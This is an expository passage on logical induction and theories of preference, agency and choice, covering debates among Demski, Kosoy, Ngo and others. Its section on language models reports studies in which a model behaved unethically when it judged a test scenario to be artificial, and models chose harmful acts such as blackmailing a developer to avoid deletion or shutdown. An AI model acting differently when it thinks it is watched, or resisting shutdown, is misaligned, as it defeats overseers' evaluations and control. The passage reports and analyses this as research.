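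Demski replied that human values do not stay within one set of concepts. He imagined trying to reconcile the values of classical economics with those of a hippie. The two outlooks describe the world in different terms, so averaging them or taking their overlap would not reconcile them. Combining them would take philosophical work, and he saw no reason to assume it would ever end in a fixed list of things over which to define a utility function. Similarly, a logical inductor never becomes an ordinary probability distribution, though it gets closer to one over time.

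Kosoy thought this confused the question of what preferences an ideal agent can have, which her framework was meant to answer, with the question of what preferences humans have. Human preferences are only partly coherent and change over time, and she thought an AI should learn how they change as it would learn any other fact about people. She saw no reason why a mathematical theory of rationality should determine how to reconcile an economist with a hippie.

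If the way desires change is a matter of psychology, a theory of rationality only has to describe settled preferences, and a weaker standard of coherence for unsettled ones is less urgent. If some revisions are more rational than others, the theory should identify which ones. Demski's proposal does this only in part. Once the agent has worked out how the economist's claims relate to the hippie's, traders can exploit it if its desirabilities are inconsistent, but it can make them consistent by siding with either the economist or the hippie.

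Kosoy also complained that the post does not specify the language in which the agent states its claims or how observations should change the claims' desirabilities, and that it proves nothing about the result. She assumed that Demski expected logical induction to fill these gaps, but said he had not met the burden of proof. The 2016 paper provides a formal language and a way to revise prices, but no theorem shows that an agent with such prices would choose well.

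### A utility function over computations

Kosoy's review offered an alternative that keeps utility functions. She had developed it with Alex Appel in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (Kosoy and Appel, 2021). It builds on infra-Bayesianism, a theory for cases where one cannot assume that the true environment is among the learner's hypotheses, as Kosoy explained in a podcast interview (AXRP, *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, 2022). An agent that is part of the universe is always in this position, because it is too small to contain a full description of the universe. It therefore works with a set of probability distributions rather than one, and chooses the policy with the best worst-case expected result across the set. In the physicalist version, each hypothesis covers both the physical world and the results of computations, and the agent's utility depends on which computations the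 universe runs and on their results. Roughly, the universe runs a computation if the universe's physical history fits only one result of that computation. For instance, once somebody has worked out 7 × 9 on a calculator, the history of the world fits only 63. A rule called the bridge transform determines which computations are running under each hypothesis, even when hypotheses describe physics in different terms, so the agent's values can stay the same when its theory of physics changes.

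Demski worried about a similar feature of Kosoy's earlier account. He asked whether an agent that left the microscopic details open and planned for the worst would fear that any unusual scientific experiment might destroy the world. Kosoy answered that the agent is not completely uncertain about these details. Its hypotheses specify them to different degrees, and it can learn which hypotheses fit.

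She conceded a more serious limitation, which she and Appel call the monotonicity principle: if the results of all computations are held fixed, running more of them can never make things worse. Suppose a selfish agent can have only two experiences, seeing a red room and seeing a green one. It must rank having both at least as high as having either alone, and either alone at least as high as neither, so it cannot want to avoid the green room. Any agent that follows this principle must regard the destruction of the universe as the worst outcome, and can never regard adding another world that has no contact with this one as bad. If the agent is selfish, its own death is the worst outcome and extra copies of itself are never bad.

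People can easily imagine worlds that would be worse than nothing, and Kosoy called this conflict with the theory the strongest objection to it. Kosoy and Appel suggest that humans may not be perfect physicalists, since evolution never required them to be. They also suggest that the mathematics may contain a mistake, or that perhaps one should accept the odd consequences.

*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) removes the principle by changing the bridge transform, but in the new version learning more can add a possibility, when it should only rule possibilities out. An agent that knows nothing about the result of a computation or its connection with physics concludes with confidence that the universe is not running the computation. If the agent is then told only the result, it concludes that the universe is running it. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* also describes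 the lack of a theory of how physicalist agents learn as the biggest remaining gap. Kosoy's alternative has the exact definitions that she found missing from Demski's post, but it too lacks a proof that such an agent would come to act well.

It also does not address Demski's second argument, which depends on an endless future. Kosoy and Appel assume a finite number of time steps and a finite list of programs.

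### A button to push eventually

Demski's example is a version of the procrastination paradox. An agent has a button and gets +10 if it ever pushes it and −10 if it never does. One can write each possible world as an endless string of digits, one per day, with a 1 for the day of the push and a 0 for every other day. No program can compute the utility of a world from this string.

1. Suppose a program could compute the utility to within 1. Given a string of nothing but zeros, it must print a number between −11 and −9 and stop.
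2. By then it has read only finitely many digits, say the first million.
3. Now give it a string of a million zeros followed by a 1. It reads the same digits and prints the same number, but the utility of this world is +10.

A computable utility function must therefore be continuous, meaning that digits far enough along the string make almost no difference. If a push on day n were worth −10 + 20 × 2^(−n), a program could stop after ten zeros and print −10, with an error below 0.01. But this function makes later pushes worth less, and Demski's agent does not mind waiting as long as it pushes the button some day.

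A commenter objected that Demski's description was awkward, since the utility is trivial to compute if the only two worlds are "the agent pushes the button at some time" and "it never does". Demski answered that an agent can only observe whether it has pushed the button so far, so its descriptions should be built from such observations. An extra digit at the front of the string could show whether a push ever comes. But then a 1 followed by endless zeros would describe no possible world, and no finite part of the string would be enough to rule it out.

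On Jeffrey's approach, the agent needs only a credence that it will push the button, which it can update as the days pass, rather than an evaluation of the whole string. Suppose it starts with a credence of 0.2 that it will never push and 0.8 × 2^(−n) that it will push on day n. Its expected utility is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6. After k days without a push, Bayes' rule gives a credence of 4 ÷ (4 + 2^k) in a later push.

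| Days without a push | Credence in a later push | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 6 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.20 | −6 |
| 10 | 0.004 | −9.9 |

The arithmetic is simple, although no program can compute the utility function behind it. An agent free to choose would push the button at once and be certain of 10.

### Kosoy's random program

Kosoy asked how often an agent would find the arithmetic this easy. It is easy here because the credences follow a simple formula, and she gave an example in which it is impossible. Somebody picks a program at random by flipping a coin for each bit, and the button is pushed on day n if the program stops after n steps. A program can read at most n bits in n steps, so one can find the probability of a push on day n by trying all 2^n sequences of flips. But the probability that the button is ever pushed is the probability that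 a random program ever stops. This number is Chaitin's constant, or Ω, and no program can compute it.

Suppose a program could compute Ω to any precision. One could then find out which programs of up to k bits ever stop:

1. Run all programs side by side and add up the probabilities of those that have stopped. A program of k bits has a probability of 2^(−k).
2. Wait until the total is less than 2^(−k) below Ω.
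3. Any program of up to k bits that is still running will run for ever, since if it stopped, the total would exceed Ω.

Computing Ω would solve the halting problem of deciding whether any given program stops, and no program can do that. The expected utility in Kosoy's example is 20Ω − 10, so no program can compute it either. Waiting does not help, because the credence in a later push still depends on Ω after any number of days.

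The example shows that moving from worlds to claims does not by itself make preferences like these manageable. An agent can have computable credences about each day and still be unable to compute the expectation it needs. A logical inductor would at least have an estimate of Ω every day. But some programs run for ever although the axioms cannot prove it, and the inductor's credence that such a program stops converges to a value above 0. Its estimate of Ω therefore converges to a value above the true one, which leaves it permanently too optimistic about the button.

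Kosoy also doubted that anybody needs such preferences. She called discontinuous utility functions strange and poorly motivated, and she was wary of generalising for its own sake when even the computable case was not well understood. Discontinuous utility functions can also leave an agent without a best policy. Suppose a push on day n were worth 10 − 1/n, and never pushing were worth −10. Pushing a day later would always be slightly better, but never pushing would be the worst option.

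Demski answered that he wanted to allow every preference that nobody can exploit, so as not to exclude some that humans have. The wish that a species never die out, for example, has the same structure as the button with the signs reversed. He also argued that computable desirabilities can describe more minds than computable utility functions. Anyone with a computable utility function and computable probabilities can derive desirabilities from them, but he knew of no constructive way to derive a utility function from desirabilities. He acknowledged that he had not proved this.

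### Putting it off for ever

In the simple version of the button problem, an agent with any doubt about what it will do later pushes the button today, because waiting can never yield more than 10. But Demski conceded that if waiting has a real benefit, an agent based on logical induction could put off pushing the button forever while believing that it would eventually do so.

To see how, suppose that pushing takes effort. Each day the agent counts the effort as a cost of 1 if it pushes that day and 0.5 if it pushes later. A push today is then worth 9. If its credence that it will never push, supposing it waits today, is 0.01, waiting is worth

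0.99 × 9.5 + 0.01 × (−10) = 9.305,

so it waits. As long as that credence stays at 0.01, it reaches the same conclusion every day.

The credences in the table would not allow this, since they make the agent less confident that it will ever push as days pass without a push. They satisfy Gaifman's condition on claims of the form "some number is F", which here requires the credence in "some day" to equal the limit of the credences in "by day n" as n grows. The logical induction criterion does not require this. Each day without a push refutes one more claim of the form "the agent pushes on day n", but no finite number of such days refutes "the agent pushes on some day".

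A trader that detects the mistake cannot exploit it. Suppose the trader sells one share of "the agent pushes on some day" every day at 99 cents. After a thousand days, it is up $990 in the plausible worlds where the push never comes, but down $10 in those where the push comes later. Both kinds of world always remain plausible, so the trader's possible losses grow without limit and it does not count as exploiting the market.

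A proof cannot correct the agent either. If the axioms proved that it would never push the button, its credence in "never" would approach 1, and it would push. So if it does wait for ever, the axioms cannot prove that it will. Demski compares its belief that it will eventually push to a belief in nonstandard numbers, which are larger than every ordinary number. The axioms of arithmetic cannot rule such numbers out, and a push on a nonstandard day would be consistent with everything the agent will ever observe. The agent has examined its own decision-making as well as it can and concluded that it will probably act. Demski says such reasoning is bound to be fallible. But he also grants that the people who built such a system might object strongly, and he regards how to correct it as a problem for AI alignment.

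In his exchange with Kosoy, he said that there is no foolproof way to tell whether an agent will procrastinate forever, so he thought people have to judge, perhaps after further reflection, what counts as doing well. If they judge that the agent should push the button now, it is failing them, and a method for teaching it human values should take that into account. Where no policy is best, he suggested aiming for a bounded loss. If a push on day n is worth 10 − 1/n, an agent that pushes on day 100 gets 9.99, and no other policy could improve on that by more than 0.01. He hoped for something like a mistake bound but said he had not yet done anything to test the idea.

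People give verdicts on particular days, so verdicts, unlike the fact they are meant to track, can settle bets, and the agent can learn to predict them. But the agent's performance is then measured by the verdicts instead of the original preference. This brings Demski closer to Kosoy's advice to start with computable preferences. It also means that observers who share the agent's confidence that it will act tomorrow would never tell it to push the button today.

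## Reading preferences off a logical inductor, 2025 and 2026

Demski's agent prices its desires separately from its credences, so a trader can compare the two. A 2026 sequence of LessWrong posts, written in a research training programme under the mentorship of Richard Ngo, who had left OpenAI to work independently, tries to do without the separate prices. The opening post treats actions and goals as special kinds of belief, and tries to read an agent's preferences from the order in which a logical inductor lists its traders. The same behaviour fits many different combinations of beliefs and desires, which is an older problem for any such attempt.

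### What behaviour leaves open

*Decomposing agency capabilities without desires* describes a version of Dennett's intentional stance in which people think of something, such as a cat or a country, as an agent if they can predict it more easily by treating it as having beliefs and desires that guide its actions. The observer works out what the agent ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicts that it will act accordingly.

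A standard objection is that this credits a bounded agent with too many beliefs. The chess player whose knight move forces mate in twelve knows the rules, sees the board and wants to win. If she ought to believe whatever follows from what she knows, the observer must credit her with the belief that the knight move wins and predict that she will play it. But she plays something else. The observer can either deny that she knows the rules or wants to win, which is absurd, or accept that she doesn't see everything that follows. Dennett can accept this, since the stance only has to predict well. But the observer then has to decide how much of what follows she does see, and each answer gives her different beliefs. Psychology may narrow the range of answers for human beings, as Cherniak proposed, but it helps less with an unfamiliar program.

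In 2018 Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved that preferences have a similar problem. They split an agent into a reward function, which states what it wants, and a planner, which turns any reward function into behaviour. The planner includes all the agent's errors and biases. An observer sees only the behaviour and has to infer both parts. Suppose an agent takes $5 every day when it could take $10. At least four pairs fit:

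| Planner | Reward for $5 | Reward for $10 |
|---|---|---|
| Always picks the best option | 1 | 0 |
| Always picks the worst option | 0 | 1 |
| Takes $5 whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 |
| Picks the option it expects to be best, but wrongly expects nothing from $10 | 0.5 | 1 |

More observations don't help, because one can build the first three pairs for any behaviour whatever.

Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help either. One pair is simpler than another if a shorter program can describe it. Any pair that fits the behaviour is enough to compute it, so the shortest program for the pair can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour alone. The first three pairs come within a small fixed number of bits of that minimum. The first, for example, can be described by the behaviour's program plus "reward whatever this program does". An account of somebody's real values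 and biases resembles the fourth row, and it has to state which of her choices are mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore expect it to be more complex than the first three. They conclude that the observer has to make assumptions about what counts as a mistake, since no amount of behaviour can provide them.

The fourth row describes the agent in Garrabrant's five-and-ten example. That explanation is possible only because Garrabrant wrote out the agent's program, including its utility function.

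### Actions and goals as beliefs

The 2026 sequence also looks inside the agent, but only at its predictions. It considers a predictor connected to the world by some mechanism that responds to its beliefs. A predictor that learns well will notice which of its beliefs come true because it holds them, and these are its actions. A companion post, *A case for LLMs as Self-predictors*, gives the example "I grab that glass of water", which is an action because whenever I believe I will grab the glass, I do.

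This is too broad, because "I will be hydrated" also tends to come true when I believe it, though it is a consequence of drinking and not something I do directly. The companion post therefore also requires that actions be a smallest set of self-fulfilling beliefs that separates the rest of the predictor's beliefs from the mechanism that moves it. Once one knows the beliefs in this set, the others give no further information about what the mechanism will do. Statisticians call such a separating set a Markov blanket.

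Goals come next. *an informal definition of goals for embedded agents* defines them as events that are likely, but only if the agent acts to make them happen. With some invented credences for the person with the glass, the definition works like this:

| Claim | Credence | Credence if she leaves the glass alone | Goal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| She will be hydrated | 0.95 | 0.05 | Yes |
| The sun will rise | 1.00 | 1.00 | No |
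| She will freeze | 0.01 | 0.01 | No |
| Her fingerprints will be on the glass | 0.95 | 0.00 | Yes |

The first three claims come from the companion post, and the definition classifies them sensibly. It gets the fourth wrong because it counts every foreseen side effect as a goal. She foresees the fingerprints, and they depend on her action, but she doesn't want them. To exclude them, one would have to ask whether she would still grab the glass if doing so left no fingerprints, and answering that again requires knowing what she wants.

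The third column is a particular problem for a logical inductor. If the agent always grabs the glass, no trader can profit from correcting what it expects to happen if it leaves the glass alone, just as with the untaken $10. The agent could give a sunrise a credence of 0.001 conditional on leaving the glass alone, and the sunrise would then count as one of its goals. So the criterion doesn't guarantee that the credences used in the definition are reasonable.

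The definition also leaves out ambitions that look unlikely at first. A child who will one day win an Olympic medal probably doesn't expect to. *A case for LLMs as Self-predictors* suggests that she has a bias towards the belief "I will win an Olympic medal", so strong that when it conflicts with her beliefs about what she will eat and how she will train, those beliefs change and her behaviour follows them.

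All of this is a research plan. The 2016 paper proves that a logical inductor learns its own credences, with an error that shrinks to zero, so the kind of predictor the definitions require exists. But nobody has proved that such a predictor has a well-defined set of actions once it controls something, and *A case for LLMs as Self-predictors* lists a full mathematical model among the things still missing.

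### Preferences from the order of the traders

Biases like the Olympian's fit naturally into a logical inductor, because traders near the top of the list have more money to move prices with. The sequence proposes that the order of the traders gives an inductor preferences without a utility function. The following example, which is not from the sequence, shows how that could work.

Suppose an agent grabs a glass each day if its credence that it will do so is above 0.5. One trader buys 1 − p shares of "the agent grabs the glass" when the price is p, and so pushes the price towards 1. Another sells p shares and pushes towards 0. Nobody else bets on the claim, and each bet settles the next day. If the buyer is first on the list and the seller second, their total weights are 1/2 and 1/4, and their orders cancel when

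1/2 × (1 − p) = 1/4 × p,

which gives a price of 0.67. The agent grabs the glass, the buyer wins and the seller loses. As this repeats, the copies of the seller run out of money one after another, and the price rises towards 1. If the seller is first, the opening price is 0.33, the agent leaves the glass alone, and the price falls towards 0.

Both agents eventually predict themselves correctly, so the criterion doesn't rule out either. They have the same mechanism and the same information, but one keeps grabbing the glass forever and the other never does. The order of the list is the only thing in them that might be called a preference.

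The agent's behaviour also depends on how much money each trader has and how heavily it bets, not just on the order. If the seller is second but offers ten times as many shares, it can push the opening price down to about 0.2 before Budgeter's limits stop it, and the agent leaves the glass alone. Many different lists produce the same behaviour, so an observer can't recover the list from behaviour alone.

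The author also admits that an inductor's bias can't serve as a decision about what not to think about, which is what a bounded agent needs. The inductor can't skip a trader with a tiny weight, because a tiny share of unlimited winnings is still unlimited. It has to run every trader eventually, though it gives some of them little influence.

### An agent that always takes five

The sequence applies this idea to Garrabrant's example, in which a dominant trader keeps an agent from ever taking $10. Garrabrant presented the example as a failure of decision theory. The sequence interprets it as showing that the agent strongly prefers $5, and that a utility function ranking $10 higher therefore doesn't fit its behaviour. Changing the order of the traders can produce an agent that takes $10.

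This moves the agent from the fourth row of the earlier table to the first. Both rows fit its behaviour, but they describe what happens inside it differently. The agent's utility function gives ten twice the value of five, and the agent takes five only because it has a false expectation about ten. Correcting only that expectation makes the same program take ten. Similarly, a person who avoids a restaurant only because she wrongly believes it has closed has no preference against eating there.

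The reading is more convincing for an agent that has no utility function, like the one with the glass. The order of the traders doesn't distort such an agent's pursuit of something else, because the agent pursues nothing else.

### Whether such an agent can be incoherent

A reviewer of the sequence worried that it recognises only revealed preferences, meaning those an agent shows by what it does. If the agent prefers whatever it does, it seems unable to go wrong. The author agrees that revealed preferences are the only ones there are, because preferences are a concept for predicting actions, but argues that the agent can still have an internal conflict. If its revealed preference for taking five causes prediction errors within the inductor, then some wealthy trader is pushing up the probability of taking ten and has a real chance of winning in the end.

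The example with the glass starts with such a conflict. The agent grabs the glass although its credence that it would was only 0.67, and a trader is betting the other way. But that trader loses money every day, so the conflict disappears without changing what the agent does. A trader with a good record on other questions could bring in more money and reverse the outcome. The agent would become consistent either way, and neither result would be a correction.

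The agent in the five-and-ten problem has no conflict of the required kind. It predicts that it will take five and that this will bring 0.5, and it is right about both. Other traders bet that ten would bring more, but their bets depend on an action that never happens, so they never win anything. The agent therefore passes the test. If it explored, the trader backing five would go bankrupt and the agent would switch to ten. So whether its preference counts as stable depends on how often it tries other actions.

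Money pumps show the weakness of the test more clearly. If the academic with three contracts has been through her circle of swaps before, she can predict every swap perfectly. Her credences about her own actions are accurate, so no trader can profit from them, yet she loses $60 a round. The criterion protects the inductor only against traders who win the internal money used to keep score, not against losing real dollars. In Demski's proposal, a trader could exploit her circular preferences, because she would also have to state how desirable each contract is, and three numbers can't each be higher than the next in a circle. An account that reads preferences off actions doesn't include these desirability numbers, so it loses most of this protection.

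*A case for LLMs as Self-predictors* expects the protection to come from outside. It notes that the usual argument for maximising utility is that others can exploit an agent that doesn't, and suggests that self-predictors with enough computing power might come close to maximising it. It expects intelligent self-predictors at least to meet some weaker standard of the kind that logical inductors meet. This is reasonable for agents that deal with clever opponents and can notice their losses. But a loss can teach an agent something only if the agent minds losing money, so the account again depends on the agent wanting something.

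A different kind of agent acts against its own predictions. It goes right whenever its credence that it will go left is above 0.5, and goes left otherwise. *what would i do self prediction in simple algorithms*, a 2020 post by Garrabrant, explains how to prove what such agents do by assuming that the credence does not converge as claimed and looking for a trade that exploits this. If the credence in "left" rose above 0.6 infinitely often, a trader could buy shares in "right" on those days for about 40 cents. The agent would go right every time, and each share would pay $1. The reverse trade works if the credence falls below 0.4 infinitely often, and the same argument applies to any other margin around 0.5, so the credence must approach 0.5. The agent's predictions never improve on a coin toss. Although it moves every day, it performs no actions by the definition, because believing that it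 will go left makes it go right.

### Evidence from language models

*A case for LLMs as Self-predictors* argues that large language models are predictors of this kind. Its main evidence is a study of Gemini 3.1 Pro by Google DeepMind's interpretability team. The model often recognised that a test scenario was artificial and behaved unethically anyway. It tended to avoid the unethical option if it suspected a trap, but might choose it if it thought the scenario was a puzzle or a simulation. The paper argues that a system with a stable preference between being deleted and blackmailing a developer would want the same outcome in every setting, whereas a predictor would work out which story it was in and continue it.

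The study is consistent with that account but doesn't establish it, because Armstrong and Mindermann's problem also applies here. A system with perfectly stable preferences that cared only about harm to real people would also behave worse when it believed it was in a simulation.

The post also cites an experiment from the paper *The Artificial Self*, in which a model was given a goal and had to choose between a harmful act and being shut down. Changing how the instructions described the model's identity affected its choices about as much as changing the goal. The author thinks this is what one should expect if a system's goals follow from its picture of itself. The result at least counts against treating the stated goal as the system's utility function.

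### Choice when beliefs settle

If actions are beliefs, deciding what to do means working out what one will do. The author suggests that people experience this as choice because they can't foresee where their own reasoning will lead. A logical inductor's beliefs converge, so its uncertainty about itself fades. The author finds it unpleasant that, on this view, the inductor loses its agency as it approaches ideal rationality.

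The consequence holds for an agent with settled habits, such as the one with the glass, which eventually has nothing left to decide. It doesn't hold for every agent, because the convergence theorem covers each sentence separately and every day brings a new sentence about that day's action. The agent that contradicts its own predictions stays at even odds on each new day, and an agent that explores can't predict which days it will explore on.

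Ngo suggested looking for choice in the self-describing reasoner of 2013, which knows its own credences to any finite precision but never exactly. Let H be "the agent raises its hand", and suppose it does so if and only if P(H) is above 1/2.

1. P(H) can't lie strictly between 1/2 and 1, because the reasoner would know that it was above 1/2 and so be certain of H. For the mirror-image reason, it can't lie strictly between 0 and 1/2.
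2. If P(H) is 1, the reasoner is certain that P(H) is above 1/2, which agrees with its certainty of H. If P(H) is 0, it is certain of the opposite, and this agrees too.
3. If P(H) is exactly 1/2, the reasoner knows only that its credence is extremely close to 1/2. It can't tell on which side, so it can consistently remain undecided.

Three answers are consistent, and the theory allows any of them. The hope is that this freedom, along with the tiny uncertainty that never goes away, could be the basis of a theory of choice and perhaps of a new decision theory.

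Such reasoners provably exist, but the theory of choice is still only a hope, because nothing yet explains how an agent would select one of the answers. The 2013 proof also gives no way to compute any of them. A logical inductor has a similar freedom in a form that a program can use, since the order of its traders decided whether the agent grabbed the glass. But its designer fixed that order before the agent existed, so it is an odd place to look for the agent's own choice.

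### Goals held by the parts of an agent

Ngo's own proposal, from 2025, starts with several sets of goals instead of none. He wants a scale-free theory of agency, one that applies in the same way to the parts of a mind, a person, a company and a country. In his approach, which he calls coalitional agency, an agent is a coalition of smaller agents, each with its own beliefs and goals. He presents it as a rough sketch that includes half-formed ideas.

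He argues against the standard theory by considering what happens when agents merge. Suppose Alice and Bob each care only about how many cakes they get, and value every cake equally. If they form a single agent that maximises a weighted average of their utilities, it either gives all the cakes to Alice, gives them all to Bob, or weights the two equally and doesn't care who gets them, in which case the slightest incentive can sway it. Alice and Bob might want the new agent to value fairness between them, but no weighted average includes that. An agent that maximises expected utility also can't prefer tossing a coin for the cakes to both outright allocations, because the toss's expected utility is only the average of theirs.

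One commenter replied that the indifferent agent is a good bargain. Say there are 100 hours for baking, and a cake takes one hour for one party and two for the other, with even odds on which is which. If each gets half the hours, each receives 50 or 25 cakes, an average of 37.5. If all the hours go to the party whose cakes take one hour, each receives 100 or none, an average of 50. Ngo accepted this for ideal bargainers but thought it fails as soon as the bargaining is slightly less ideal, because the loser has a strong incentive to go back on the deal once the outcome is known.

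Another commenter argued that two agents who merge should never settle for an arrangement if another would be better for both, and that avoiding this means maximising some weighted sum of their utilities. Ngo replied with the example of a marriage in which each partner is responsible for some of the decisions. When they can't consult each other, their actions will sometimes conflict. They could prevent this by making one of them a dictator who takes the other's wishes into account, but neither would trust the other with that much power. So they keep their separate powers and accept some inconsistency, as democracies do. A third commenter pointed to a technical remedy: the two agents watch each other build a successor with an agreed program, then hand over their resources to it. Ngo thought this solved the problem only if the agents' goals are written explicitly in their programs, which isn't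 the case for a neural network that nobody can interpret.

Desires can therefore be incoherent for a reason unrelated to limited computing power. A couple or a country may see that its decisions conflict and still prefer the conflict to the only available way to resolve it, however much time it has to think.

Logical induction is more an inspiration for this work than a foundation. Ngo once thought that this kind of research focused too much on agents with unlimited computing power. He later came to value it as the study of idealised interactions among many agents, and he counts logical induction among the best of it because it is both idealised and multi-agent. In his sketch, the parts of an agent could make predictions through a prediction market, choose actions through auctions and combine their values by voting.

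The 2016 theorems don't automatically extend to such a coalition, because a trader in a logical inductor is a betting rule with no preferences about what the agent does. A part with goals of its own might bet to change the outcome. In the example with the glass, a part that wanted the glass left alone could sell shares until the price fell below 0.5. The agent would then leave the glass alone, and the part would profit from a bet whose outcome it had caused. Ngo raises a related question about a version of the five-and-ten problem in which one part works out the value of taking five and another the value of taking ten. The agent gets the right answer only if the parts reason about each other correctly, and he hopes that a scale-free theory could specify how they should do this.
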